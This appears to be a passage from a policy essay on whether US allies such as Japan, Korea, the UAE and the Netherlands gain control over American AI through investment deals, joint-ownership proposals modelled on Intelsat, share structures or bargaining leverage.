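The harsher terms last until the extra American receipts equal the full amount Japan declined to pay. If Japan turned down a $4 billion project, and this one kept earning $3 billion a year, that would take 16 years. More projects in the portfolio would shorten the time. Refusing would eventually cost Japan as much as paying for the project and getting nothing back, although the loss would come slowly.

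The even split also means that a project has to earn twice what Japan is owed. Over 20 years, with interest falling as Japan gets its principal back, Japan can claim $10 billion in principal and $5.25 billion in interest. To pay that, the project has to generate $30.5 billion in free cash, twice what an ordinary loan on the same terms would require. Any shortfall carries over to later years, but only the same project's earnings can cover it.

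Chou and others describe the 90–10 split as starting only after Japan has recovered its investment. Under the definitions in the memorandum's appendix, however, it starts once Japan has received one period's interest and principal. In a good year, the United States can therefore take 90% of the surplus before Japan has recovered most of its investment.

Chou still likes the terms, reading Japan's stake as something close to a debt, which ranks ahead of shareholders if a project fails, plus a 10 percent share of the profits after the debt is paid off. But Japan has no repayment date or collateral, as a normal lender often would, only a claim on whatever cash the American-run vehicle has available. *From Reciprocal Tariffs to Economic Security*, an analysis on the Japanese site Nippon.com, reports that some insiders see JBIC and the state's export insurer, NEXI, as absorbing possible losses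 to secure the lower tariff. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has said that the projects carry "virtually no risk". If he is wrong, Japan will bear most of the loss, so the argument that whoever bears the risk should decide counts against American control here.

### What Japan has paid for

Lenders had approved about $11 billion for five projects by the end of September 2026, according to a Finance Ministry paper described in a Japanese news site article, *対米投資のJBIC事業規模10兆円、財務省が圧縮を論点に 融資承諾は見込み総額の約8.4％* (春夏冬, 2026). The announced total was about $130 billion, including two projects that had no loans yet.

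| Project | Announced size | Loans approved by end of September 2026 | Use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas power, Ohio | $33.3 bn | $5.92 bn | Power for a new data center |
| Gas power, Pennsylvania | $17 bn | $2.40 bn | Some power for data centers |
| Gas power, Texas | $16 bn | $2.21 bn | Some power for data centers |
| Crude oil exports | $2.1 bn | $0.42 bn | None |
| Synthetic diamonds | $0.6 bn | $0.02 bn | Tools for making chip parts, among other uses |
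| Small nuclear reactors, Tennessee and Alabama | up to $40 bn | None | Possibly power |
| Chip plants, New York | $10 bn, up to $21 bn | None | Older types of chip, some for data centers |

About 96 percent of the approved money is for the three gas projects, so most of it serves AI indirectly. The clearest case is in Ohio, where Reuters (2026) reported in March that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, would build a 9.2-gigawatt plant on federal land to power a new data center. A plant that size could supply about nine million American homes. JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026) describes it as "integrated with data center development". The bank expects data centers to be among the customers of the Pennsylvania and Texas projects.

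The New York plants are the first chip project. Akazawa praised them as important for the two countries' lead in AI, according to Tuoi Tre News' *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (2026). But they will make older generations of chips for cars, phones, industrial machines and some data-center equipment, not the advanced processors that train frontier models. The first plant should open in 2029. *対米投資で初の半導体案件、NY州に約100億ドル 年内着工、最大210億ドルへ拡大も* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Japan will supply the money and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries will provide the technology and run the plants.

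Japan's money has so far bought electricity for American AI, and has perhaps replaced money that American companies would have spent on power themselves. None of the seven projects gives Japan computing time, model access or safety information. Japan's access to American research supercomputers comes from a separate agreement, the Genesis Mission.

### Korea's memorandum and the Emirati bargain

South Korea signed a similar memorandum on 14 November 2025. It covers $350 billion, of which $150 billion is for shipbuilding and $200 billion for other strategic sectors. As in the Japanese deal, the president selects the projects, the commerce secretary chairs the committee, and the two countries split the cash evenly at first and then 90–10 in America's favour.

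Seoul argued that raising so many dollars quickly could destabilise its currency, and it secured limits that Japan lacks. It does not have to pay more than $20 billion a year toward its $200 billion commitment, which spreads the payments over at least ten years, while Japan's deadline is January 2029. Korea can also ask to pay less, or later, if the won becomes unstable, although the United States has promised only to consider such a request. Allies can evidently negotiate better payment terms even when the United States keeps control and they have no vote.

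The United Arab Emirates made a deal much more closely tied to AI. In May 2025 it committed to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those at home. The benchmark is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which starts with Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that is a project of the Emirati company G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. If G42 builds the whole campus, the UAE will have to back at least another five gigawatts in the United States.

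In exchange, the Emirates get chips. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a preliminary agreement to export up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with about 100,000 going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the Emirates. Chavez expected the export licenses to ban Chinese technology and staff and give the United States inspection rights. G42 would own the site, and OpenAI and other American companies would run the AI systems on it. The first chips arrived in May 2026, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start by the end of the year, according to *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026).

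The Emirates, which are not a US treaty ally, have been promised computing power on their own territory, while Japan and South Korea, which are treaty allies, got mainly tariff relief and a claim on profits. The EU's trade deal has no investment vehicle but includes a commitment to buy $40 billion of American AI chips (Stan, 2026, *Japan says progress made on $550B pact*). The EU therefore contributes as a customer and at least owns what it pays for.

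### What Gulf investors own

Gulf funds hold shares in most of the leading American AI companies. MGX, Abu Dhabi's technology investor, took part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026 and in a round for Elon Musk's xAI. HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, put $3 billion into xAI shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX, and called itself a "significant" minority shareholder. Hancock's survey of these holdings lists no board seats, vetoes or voting agreements.

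The stakes are also small. All the investors in Anthropic's May round together bought less than 7 percent of the company, which was valued at $965 billion. Even if HUMAIN's stake had tripled in value by June, it would have been about half a percent of SpaceX at its expected listing price. The known terms also give investors little control. In 2024 the Emirati fund Mubadala bought about $500 million of nonvoting Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Anthropic is also unusual in that a trust with no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of its directors.

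American law encourages foreign investors to stay passive, because passive investments face fewer obstacles. CFIUS, the interagency committee that reviews foreign investment, can examine even a small stake in a company with critical technology if the investor also gets a board seat, access to nonpublic technical information or a role in decisions about the technology.

Some Gulf investors have real power over American industry, but not over the companies that build frontier models. Mubadala has long been the majority owner of GlobalFoundries, which will run the New York plants that Japan is paying for. American companies have also asked Gulf companies for more control than they have given them. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, it got a board seat, a joint compliance committee, and a binding agreement with financial penalties and arbitration in London.

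### Coercion

The most obvious objection is that Japan and Korea did not choose these terms freely. Trump had threatened a 25 percent tariff on most Japanese goods, and Japan's promise of $550 billion helped bring it down to 15 percent. That is still well above what most Japanese goods faced before 2025, so the "return" in tariffs is partial relief from tariffs the United States had just imposed. In January 2026, after the deal with Korea was signed, Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Korea for failing to carry out its side, then withdrew the threat, according to a Reuters report carried in 金融界's *美日传大消息！路透：摩根大通等银行拟助力日本5500亿美元对美投资融资* (2026).

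Chou accepts that the tariff clause exists to give Washington leverage, and notes that the president could use it after any Japanese refusal, including the first. But Chou thinks this pressure is useful, because cautious Japanese companies hold on to cash and avoid projects that would benefit both countries. Japan's trade ministry told Reuters that either side can propose ideas and that ideas can be rejected.

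The US Supreme Court provided a partial test in February 2026, when it struck down the administration's "reciprocal" tariffs on trading partners. The administration replaced them with a uniform 10 percent tariff, which it soon planned to raise to 15 percent, according to Adnkronos' *Akazawa Leaves for U.S. for Investment Talks* (2026). Countries that had promised no investment would pay the same rate as Japan, so the deal was worth less to Japan. Yet Japan agreed to a second round of projects in March and a third in October. It probably sees some value in the projects, but it probably also fears other kinds of pressure, since the ruling did not affect the separate tariffs on cars, its most important export to the United States.

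### Weak commitment

Allies with no control might also delay their contributions. Olson and Zeckhauser expected an ally that gives up influence to contribute less, and Japan's approvals seem at first to fit that prediction. The $11 billion approved by September 2026 is 2 percent of the $550 billion Japan promised. To reach the full amount, Japan would have to approve almost $20 billion a month until January 2029.

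Japan's Finance Ministry is uneasy too. JBIC wants to plan for about 10 trillion yen of business under the initiative in the next fiscal year. 春夏冬 reports that ministry officials asked whether JBIC should lower that figure to match actual progress, questioned a request for 378 billion yen of new government capital for the bank, and noted that little information about the projects was public.

Japan's banks are reluctant to lend because they hold mostly yen and find long-term dollars expensive. The Tokyo branches of Citibank and JPMorgan Chase are providing about two thirds of the loans for the Pennsylvania and Texas plants, with insurance from NEXI, according to JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in Pennsylvania, United States* (2026) and *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in Texas, United States* (2026). Much of the "Japanese" money is therefore American bank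 lending on which the Japanese state carries the risk.

Some of the delay may be because lenders release money for power plants in stages as construction proceeds. Approvals also rose from about $2.2 billion in July to $11 billion at the end of September. The United States is responsible for some of the delay too, since Akazawa told parliament in March that the timing of projects depends partly on the United States, which proposes them. If so, putting one government in charge has not made decisions especially fast, which weakens the claim that a joint board would be fatally slow.

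### Influence through capital

Other critics worry that allied money, especially from Gulf monarchies, will buy too much influence. Defenders answer that non-voting shares give no control, that CFIUS can block dangerous deals, and that Washington can use export licenses to cut off the supply of new chips.

Investors can have influence without formal rights, however. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff in a leaked July 2025 message that the company would seek Gulf money as a purely financial investment. He acknowledged that the prospect of further investment could give the investors some soft power, making their later requests harder to refuse. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars every year has reason to keep its investors happy even if they cannot vote.

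Chavez is more concerned about what the Gulf states own at home. Without effective oversight, the new data centers could become American "in name only", running American technology for purposes that do not serve American interests. In October 2025, when Chavez wrote, Stargate UAE had no formal oversight agreement like the one between Microsoft and G42. Chavez recommends similar formal rules for every project. Microsoft, which has $1.5 billion at stake, can take its Emirati partner to arbitration. Japan has no such right against the United States, although it has promised $550 billion.

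## The case for joint ownership with votes

Microsoft negotiated rights over G42 when it bought part of the company. An allied government could try the same with a US-led program, paying part of the cost in return for a share of the profits and votes on what the program trains and releases. No allied government is known to have such votes today. Researchers who propose joint ownership disagree about who should hold the shares and whether Washington would ever let allies vote.

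### What allies would bring as part-owners

The usual argument for joint ownership starts with cost. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed that the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies build frontier models together. Belfield estimated that one training run cost $10 million to $100 million at the time and would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. The data center for such a run would cost about ten times as much. Even the largest company would be risking its future by spending that much, so governments might have to pool their money, as they did for the particle accelerators at CERN.

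Companies have since spent more than that argument assumed, as the four biggest spenders' plans for 2026 show. Anthropic (2026) announced in November that it had raised nearly $118 billion, before expenses, by selling shares. Private investors are paying for what Belfield expected to require government funding, so cost is a weaker argument for joint ownership than it was in 2024.

Joint ownership could still make allied money count for more. In Olson and Zeckhauser's 1966 model of alliances, an ally's contribution often replaces the leader's instead of adding to it. The philosopher William MacAskill tries to avoid this in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Each founding government would pay in proportion to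 its share, which is close to the remedy Olson and Zeckhauser proposed. The project would then fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants the extra size to put the project far enough ahead of its rivals that it can slow down when the work becomes dangerous.

Allies already supply chips and talent, and Belfield also points to cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. Governments that own part of the project have a reason to give it priority for chips and to press their manufacturers to expand. Joint ownership may also make some researchers more willing to join. MacAskill expects foreign researchers to become nervous about building AGI if one country will control it. He also thinks the best American researchers might more readily accept a government project, with its tiresome security rules, if other governments had a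 share in it.

Belfield argues that an allied project would be more legitimate because AI may change whole societies, and those changes need the consent of more people than one company's directors or one country's voters. Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security, behind the national project, and last on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's own judgment, but they show that even a supporter of the allied project sees weaknesses in its security and feasibility.

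The most important argument is that part-owners could check any one government, including the American one. A government with AGI could automate much of its army, police and intelligence work, and would then depend less on people who might refuse an order. MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to abuse that power than a single democracy, because each member fears domination by the others and will insist on safeguards. Belfield adds that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, since an American president could not easily persuade several allies to join one in secret. Belfield contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, which the American government hid even from the vice president, and in which Britain had little influence despite the right of consent it won in the Quebec Agreement of 1943.

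For all this to work, the allies have to be able to refuse. Whether they can depends on how the votes are divided.

### How Intelsat shared control

The best-known precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar studied it in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

By 1961 the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and sent the first person into space, but the United States led in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in space, and a network that reached developing countries would spread American influence there. The likely alternative was a private AT&T network that would have served mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a global system with other countries.

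No ally forced Washington to share. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and could have raised more. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc instead, and the United States brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. But the United States needed other countries to allow ground stations on their soil and reserve radio frequencies.

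Intelsat's interim agreements of August 1964 used weighted voting, in which each member's votes follow its share of money, equity or use. Intelsat based votes on use, which it estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The United States got 60.1 percent of the votes, the Europeans got about 31 percent, and Canada, Japan and Australia together got 8.5 percent.

The United States could decide ordinary questions alone, but fourteen listed decisions needed another 12.5 points on top of the American votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together were 4 points short of that, so the Europeans had a blocking minority, meaning they could defeat a decision if they all refused to support it. If those three sided with Washington, European countries with 4 points between them could break the block by changing sides.

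For some of the fourteen, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 points, so the United States could then go ahead against a united Europe only if all three supported it. A European bloc could therefore delay a budget for 60 days, but needed at least one of the three on its side to block it after that.

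The allies could never outvote the United States, however. Newcomers could receive at most 17 percent of the votes, with every founder's share shrinking in proportion, and the agreements guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 percent. (By that rule the starting figure must have been nearer 61 percent than 60.1, because 83 percent of 60.1 is only 49.9.)

Besides votes, Intelsat's members received a return on their capital and free access to its inventions and technical data. Companies from member countries won contracts in proportion to their country's investment, provided that their price and quality were competitive. Few AI investors get comparable access to technical data.

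The Americans also promised to renegotiate. Talks on permanent agreements began in 1969, and the new rules took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent however much the country used the system, so the other members could outvote it on any question that needed only a simple majority. Over the following years, COMSAT lost its role managing the satellites. The United States had expected to lose influence, but it had wanted control early on, when Intelsat chose its satellites, and it got the high-orbit type that could reach poor countries with simple ground stations.

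Intelsat worked by its founders' standards. It reached every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite links for more than a decade. Members made most decisions unanimously. The voting rules may have pushed Washington to compromise before anyone had to vote, or the allies may seldom have objected to what it wanted. The vote totals alone are not enough to tell which.

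Two differences make the precedent less encouraging for AI. First, everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the promise to renegotiate was worth something to Europe. If AI helps its owner build better AI, the leader may be stronger when talks reopen, and MacAskill and Hadshar accept that Washington might then be less willing to give up control. Second, Intelsat was a commercial network. The armed forces built separate satellites for secret communications, and American export rules limited what Intelsat could learn from those satellites. The same frontier model can write software for a bank and plan a cyberattack, so governments would find it harder to share its civilian uses while keeping the military ones to themselves.

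### The votes in an "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's proposed organisation, which borrows Intelsat's name, has nine founders. Five are the members of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included because the chip industry depends on them. Taiwan could join later, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founders to make Chinese membership more likely. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project unless it gave permission. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to do the work.

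The United States would own 52 percent, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent, or just under 2 percent each on average. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not attack members or train their own frontier models without permission. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but only countries could vote.

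Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States would make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These include the principles the AI must follow, the release of a model or its weights, the choice of company and changes to the treaty. Starting a training run is not listed as a major decision, but the safety policy that governs development would need a two-thirds majority.

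How much protection the two-thirds rule gives depends on who buys the 23 percent, because shares that belong to companies drop out of the count:

| Part of the 23 percent that countries buy | Total votes | US share of votes | Extra votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Half, or 11.5 | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7.0 |
| None | 77 | 67.5% | None |

If countries buy the whole 23 percent, Washington needs almost as many extra votes as the other eight founders have. If companies buy it all, Washington has 52 of 77 votes, enough for a two-thirds majority without any ally.

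The table probably overstates the allies' voting power, since it counts the 10 percent for countries in good standing as votes. MacAskill would give board seats only to countries with more than 1 percent of the investment, and almost none of the roughly 180 countries that might share the 10 percent would come close to that. Without their votes, the United States clears two thirds of the vote alone unless other countries buy more than 11 of the 23 points.

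The remaining check on the United States is a requirement that two thirds of the founders also agree to any major decision. With nine founders that means six, so the United States would need five allies, and any four could block it, however few shares they owned. MacAskill's summary of the proposal includes this requirement, but the draft treaty at the end omits it. Under the treaty text, if companies held the 23 percent, the United States could release a model, change its principles or rewrite the treaty without any allied votes.

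Forethought published the proposal as unfinished work, and MacAskill expects many of its details to be wrong. This error is easy to correct. The drafters could put the founders' consent back into the treaty, or copy Intelsat, which required the United States to win over about 31 percent of the non-American votes (12.5 out of 39.9). With 25 non-American votes in the new organisation, the same share would be about 8 votes, slightly more than half as many as the other founders hold. MacAskill would also guard against an American takeover by putting shared off switches in the data centers and splitting the model weights among the founders.

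Belfield doubts that allies would get votes. Consensus or one vote per country would risk deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after notifying and consulting its partners. They could still object, and withdraw if the program went badly wrong. Japan already has a similar arrangement, the Consultation Committee for its $550 billion investment in the United States. But Japan faces tariffs if it refuses to pay for a project, while allies in the program Belfield describes would be free to leave. Their leaving would matter to Washington only if it needed them.

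### Buying shares instead

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a system that needs no treaty, in which American companies would build AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide, including those of rival countries. Washington could still regulate the companies and block a dangerous product, but would promise not to seize them or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom, a philosopher, argues that property law is older and more trustworthy than any new institution, and that rich and powerful people with shares in a company will help to defend it.

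Shares need not carry equal votes. In Bostrom's illustration, Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares a thousand, but every share earns the same profit. If a company has 900 Class A shares, 90 Class B and 10 Class C, the Class A holders get 90 percent of the profit and about 8 percent of the votes, while the Class C holders get 1 percent of the profit and about 85 percent of the votes. Bostrom suggests reserving the stronger classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some Class C shares for founders. An ally's influence would then depend on which class it could buy.

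Anthropic, which began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, is an example of an AI company whose ordinary shareholders cannot outvote its founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, set up five classes of stock. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the public can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each and together never have more than 49.9 percent of the vote. The company's seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share with the other 50.1 percent. The filing warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

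Even the general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The company's independent trust, whose members choose their own successors, elects the other four. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

If Japan bought 10 percent of the Class A shares, it would have about 5 percent of the general vote, and would lose whenever most of the founders took a position it opposed. If most of the founders could not agree, their votes would be split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and Japan would in effect have 10 percent of the general vote. The founders lose their share of the vote once fewer than three of them remain in the group that holds it. After that, ordinary shareholders could choose three directors, still a minority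 of the board.

Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other large business partners, including an arm of TSMC, paid about $26 billion for Class N shares alongside the public offering. These shares earn the same profit as Class A shares but have no vote except where the law requires one. If TSMC's dominance in advanced chips did not win it a vote, an allied government offering only money should not expect one. Zinner points out that suppliers instead have rights in their contracts, for example over when Anthropic can draw on the financing they have promised.

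Anthropic's rules are unusual in their details, but founders often keep control of their companies. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Bostrom acknowledges that a few people also control Alphabet and Meta. So foreigners can already buy a claim on AI profits, as Gulf funds have done, but they mostly cannot buy control, which Bostrom's model would also spread. According to Bostrom, a government that held shares in a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, could also sue in American courts if the company neglected its public mission.

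### Why Washington would agree

Washington has little obvious reason to give its allies votes in an industry it already dominates. But China is recruiting members for its own AI organisation, and an offer of part-ownership might attract governments that resent being told to pick sides. Washington had a similar reason in the 1960s, when it wanted to impress countries that might side with the Soviet Union. However, the agreements it has made since 2025 with Japan, South Korea and the Pax Silica countries give no one else a vote on AI.

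Joint ownership would also be expensive. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that price, the American 52 percent would come to $520 billion, about a hundred times the budget of the Genesis Mission. The other eight founders would together owe $150 billion, which is easier to imagine, since Japan alone has promised more than three times as much for other projects. Congress would have to spend public money on something private investors are paying for now. Companies would also have to give up their own frontier training and work as contractors, which Bostrom expects them to resist. Bostrom's model needs no new public money and can start at once, because it is close to what already exists.

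MacAskill argues that Washington would keep most of the control while gaining a monopoly and access to allied chips and talent. Much depends on how important American leaders think AI is. If they think it is about as important as electricity, they will mainly care about saving money. If they expect AI to improve itself so fast that one country could soon dominate the rest, they might give up a great deal for allied cooperation. MacAskill thinks they are more likely to take the first view, but that a joint project is more likely if they take the second. The proposal is therefore best seen as a plan to have ready in case political opinion changes suddenly. Belfield would start with a single jointly funded training run, and let governments add money and merge other projects into it only if it went well.

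The features that make the plan acceptable to Washington also weaken it as a check. An American president could sign MacAskill's draft treaty because it would constrain him so little. If the requirement for the founders' consent were restored, four allies could hold up the release of an American-built model, and the president would have to explain to Congress why New Zealand had a say in it.

### Delay

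Intelsat was set up quickly for an international organisation, but it still took two years from the American law to the signing. Egan cites a rate at which the computing power a given model needs halves every eight months, which would cut it to an eighth in two years. A joint project that started negotiating today would be designed for models that were out of date by the time its members signed.

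Running the project need not be so slow. Under MacAskill's rules, the United States could make most decisions in an afternoon, and only the major ones would wait for allies. The project could also copy Intelsat's 60-day limit. By Egan's figure, a 60-day wait would let a rival match the project's model with about 16 percent less computing power, which is a real disadvantage but hardly a fatal one. Some of the delay would also be intentional, since allies should be able to slow down a decision to release a dangerous model.

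Bostrom worries about the opposite case, in which AI improves so fast that no committee or regulator can keep up and the outcome depends on a few people's judgment. Company managers can act faster than a board of governments. But Bostrom concedes that the American government would then have to work unusually closely with the company, perhaps with American officials inside it.

### Leaks

More partners mean more people who know the secrets. Belfield recalls Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who passed the Manhattan Project's secrets to the Soviet Union, but adds that several of the other atomic spies were American. The United States also shares some of its most sensitive intelligence with the other Five Eyes countries, so it does not assume every ally will leak. Belfield would keep the joint project's computers in the United States and have American agencies vet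 staff and guard the buildings.

MacAskill would put half of the computing power on the territory of other founding countries so that Washington could not simply take it over, but this would give thieves more sites to target. Each ally therefore has to choose between a project that is easier to protect from theft and one that is harder for the US to seize. A vote by itself has neither problem, because a government can vote on releasing a model without holding a copy, though it needs enough information to know what it is voting on.

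### Concentration of power

A single project that every member country promises not to compete with would be a monopoly, possibly over the most powerful technology ever built. Several American companies now compete, and a government that wanted to misuse AI would have to coerce or persuade them one at a time. MacAskill lists the concentration of power among the main drawbacks of a joint project compared with well-regulated companies. If Washington held 52 percent and could reach a two-thirds majority alone, the allies would have given up their own frontier projects in exchange for very little control over the joint one.

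Bostrom argues for wide share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96, because 95.8 percent of people would have nothing. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for ownership of the world's shares is about 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly less unequal. This comparison is fair for profits, but it understates how concentrated control of the companies can be, since at Anthropic seven people hold just over half of the general vote.

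MacAskill defends the joint project on the grounds that its members would watch one another. This is plausible if the treaty requires the founders' consent. Any four founders could then refuse to let the project train its AI to be loyal to one country, and could block an amendment that removed this requirement. No ally could do either alone, so Canada or the Netherlands would first have to find three partners willing to defy the US.

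## The case for bargaining from an ally's own strengths

Votes and treaty rights help an ally only if it can find partners willing to use them. Some writers argue that allies should instead rely on having things the United States needs and cannot easily get elsewhere, and on having an alternative if talks fail. On this view, a rich ally whose money is easy to replace will get little, while a small country with one vital factory could do well. Bargaining theory supports this view, with some awkward conditions.

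### What each side could do alone

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash studied how two parties might divide the gains from an agreement that neither can impose. He proved that only one rule meets four modest conditions: the split wastes nothing, treats identical parties the same, does not depend on the units in which each side measures its gains, and does not change if someone removes an option that neither side would have picked. The rule measures each side's gain over its outside option, meaning what it can do for itself without an agreement, and picks the split that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible.

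Suppose a joint AI project is worth 100, and that alone the United States would get 70 and the ally 5. Under Nash's bargaining rule, the two sides choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains over going alone. If the United States takes x, it gains x − 70 and the ally gains 95 − x. The product is largest when x is 82.5, halfway between 70 and 95. The ally then gets 17.5, and each side is 12.5 better off than alone. Whenever the parties can divide the value freely, each side gets its outside option plus half of what cooperation adds.

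| Situation | US alone | Ally alone | Added by cooperating | US gets | Ally gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 | 5 | 25 | 82.5 | 17.5 |
| Ally finds a better alternative | 70 | 15 | 15 | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| Ally can also withhold something the US needs | 50 | 15 | 35 | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| Ally brings only money the US could borrow elsewhere | 95 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 5 |

A better alternative makes cooperation less valuable overall, but the ally gets 5 more. If the ally can also withhold something the United States would struggle to replace, its share rises to 32.5. An ally that brings only replaceable money gets 5, the same as it would have had alone, no matter how much it pays.

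The ally gains only half of any improvement in its outside option. Raising that option from 5 to 15 earned it 5, so an alternative that costs more than 5 to build isn't worth building for bargaining alone, though it may still be worth having as insurance. The rule also assumes that the ally would walk away if talks failed. An ally with 15 elsewhere would lose 2.5 by turning down an offer of 17.5, so Washington may guess that it would accept.

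### Making the United States depend on its allies

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, has made the fullest case for mutual dependence. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, he argued that a country without frontier AI needs to contribute something that gives its stronger ally a reason to share. The contribution has to matter enough that the ally cannot simply exploit the country's dependence.

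The Dutch company ASML is the obvious example because it has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. It produces about 70 a year. Each machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second to make the light that prints a chip's circuits. Even ASML depends on two German firms. Zeiss is the only maker of the mirrors, and Trumpf supplies the lasers.

Japanese companies make most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on, and supply many of the silicon wafers beneath it. South Korea's leading memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are in a weaker position than ASML because an American company, Micron, also makes fast memory for AI chips.

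Leicht would have allies use such positions to secure guaranteed access to American models. Leicht's essay on importing AI favors a "compute for access" deal, in which an ally helps an American company build data centers. In return, the company agrees with the ally's government on which models officials can use and on terms that protect the ally's businesses. Leicht told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that allies should sign with companies instead of with Washington, because a company with billions of dollars invested in an allied country would lobby against any order to cut that country off.

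Such a contract can protect an ally from a supplier that raises its prices, if the ally can switch to another. It gives less protection if computing power runs short and the supplier diverts what it has to its own training or its American customers. Leicht concedes that nothing fully protects an importer from a complete cut-off. European allies could keep a weaker model, such as one from the French company Mistral, as a shared fallback.

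### Sites for data centers

American voters' opposition to data centers may be strengthening the allies' bargaining position. In a Gallup poll cited in the Washington Examiner's *Data centers* (2026), 71 percent of respondents opposed building data centers in their neighborhoods. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict them. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*.

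At the end of that month, Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026) proposed global partnerships in *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem*. They also want American companies and politicians to rebuild trust in AI at home, so that the country keeps its edge over China. In Nash's terms, local opposition lowers what the United States can achieve alone, even if no ally threatens anything.

Leicht thinks several allies have electricity to spare, from renewables in Australia, Scandinavia and the Iberian peninsula and from nuclear power in France and Finland. Germany is notoriously slow to build, but it built gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

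But land and power are much easier to replace than ASML's machines. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, suggests that American companies may prefer Latin America, where they expect less resistance, and the Gulf states are already building data centers. A finished data center is hard to move, so the host's bargaining position improves once the company has paid for it. The company can still refuse to send new chips when the old ones wear out or become outdated. Hosting also brings a security risk. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target these sites to hurt their rivals.

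### How much ASML won for the Dutch

The best evidence on whether such positions bring influence comes from talks between the United States and the Netherlands from 2022 to 2024. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials from both governments. Washington wanted the Dutch to restrict Chinese purchases of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, an older type than EUV that can still make fairly advanced chips.

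At first the Dutch seemed to do well. The United States restricted its own equipment makers in October 2022, before asking its allies to follow, and American officials called this a down payment. The two governments reached a deal in January 2023, but the Dutch didn't issue their rules until June. ASML then received licenses to keep shipping to China until January 2024. China's share of its sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

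Dylan's interviews suggest otherwise. The governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licenses for the most advanced of these machines in January 2024, after American complaints. In October 2023 the US extended its controls to some less advanced Dutch machines, and the Dutch adopted matching rules a year later. The US could have gone further from the start with the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. The former US officials said the main reason for holding back was that the Biden administration valued its alliances. None of them cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

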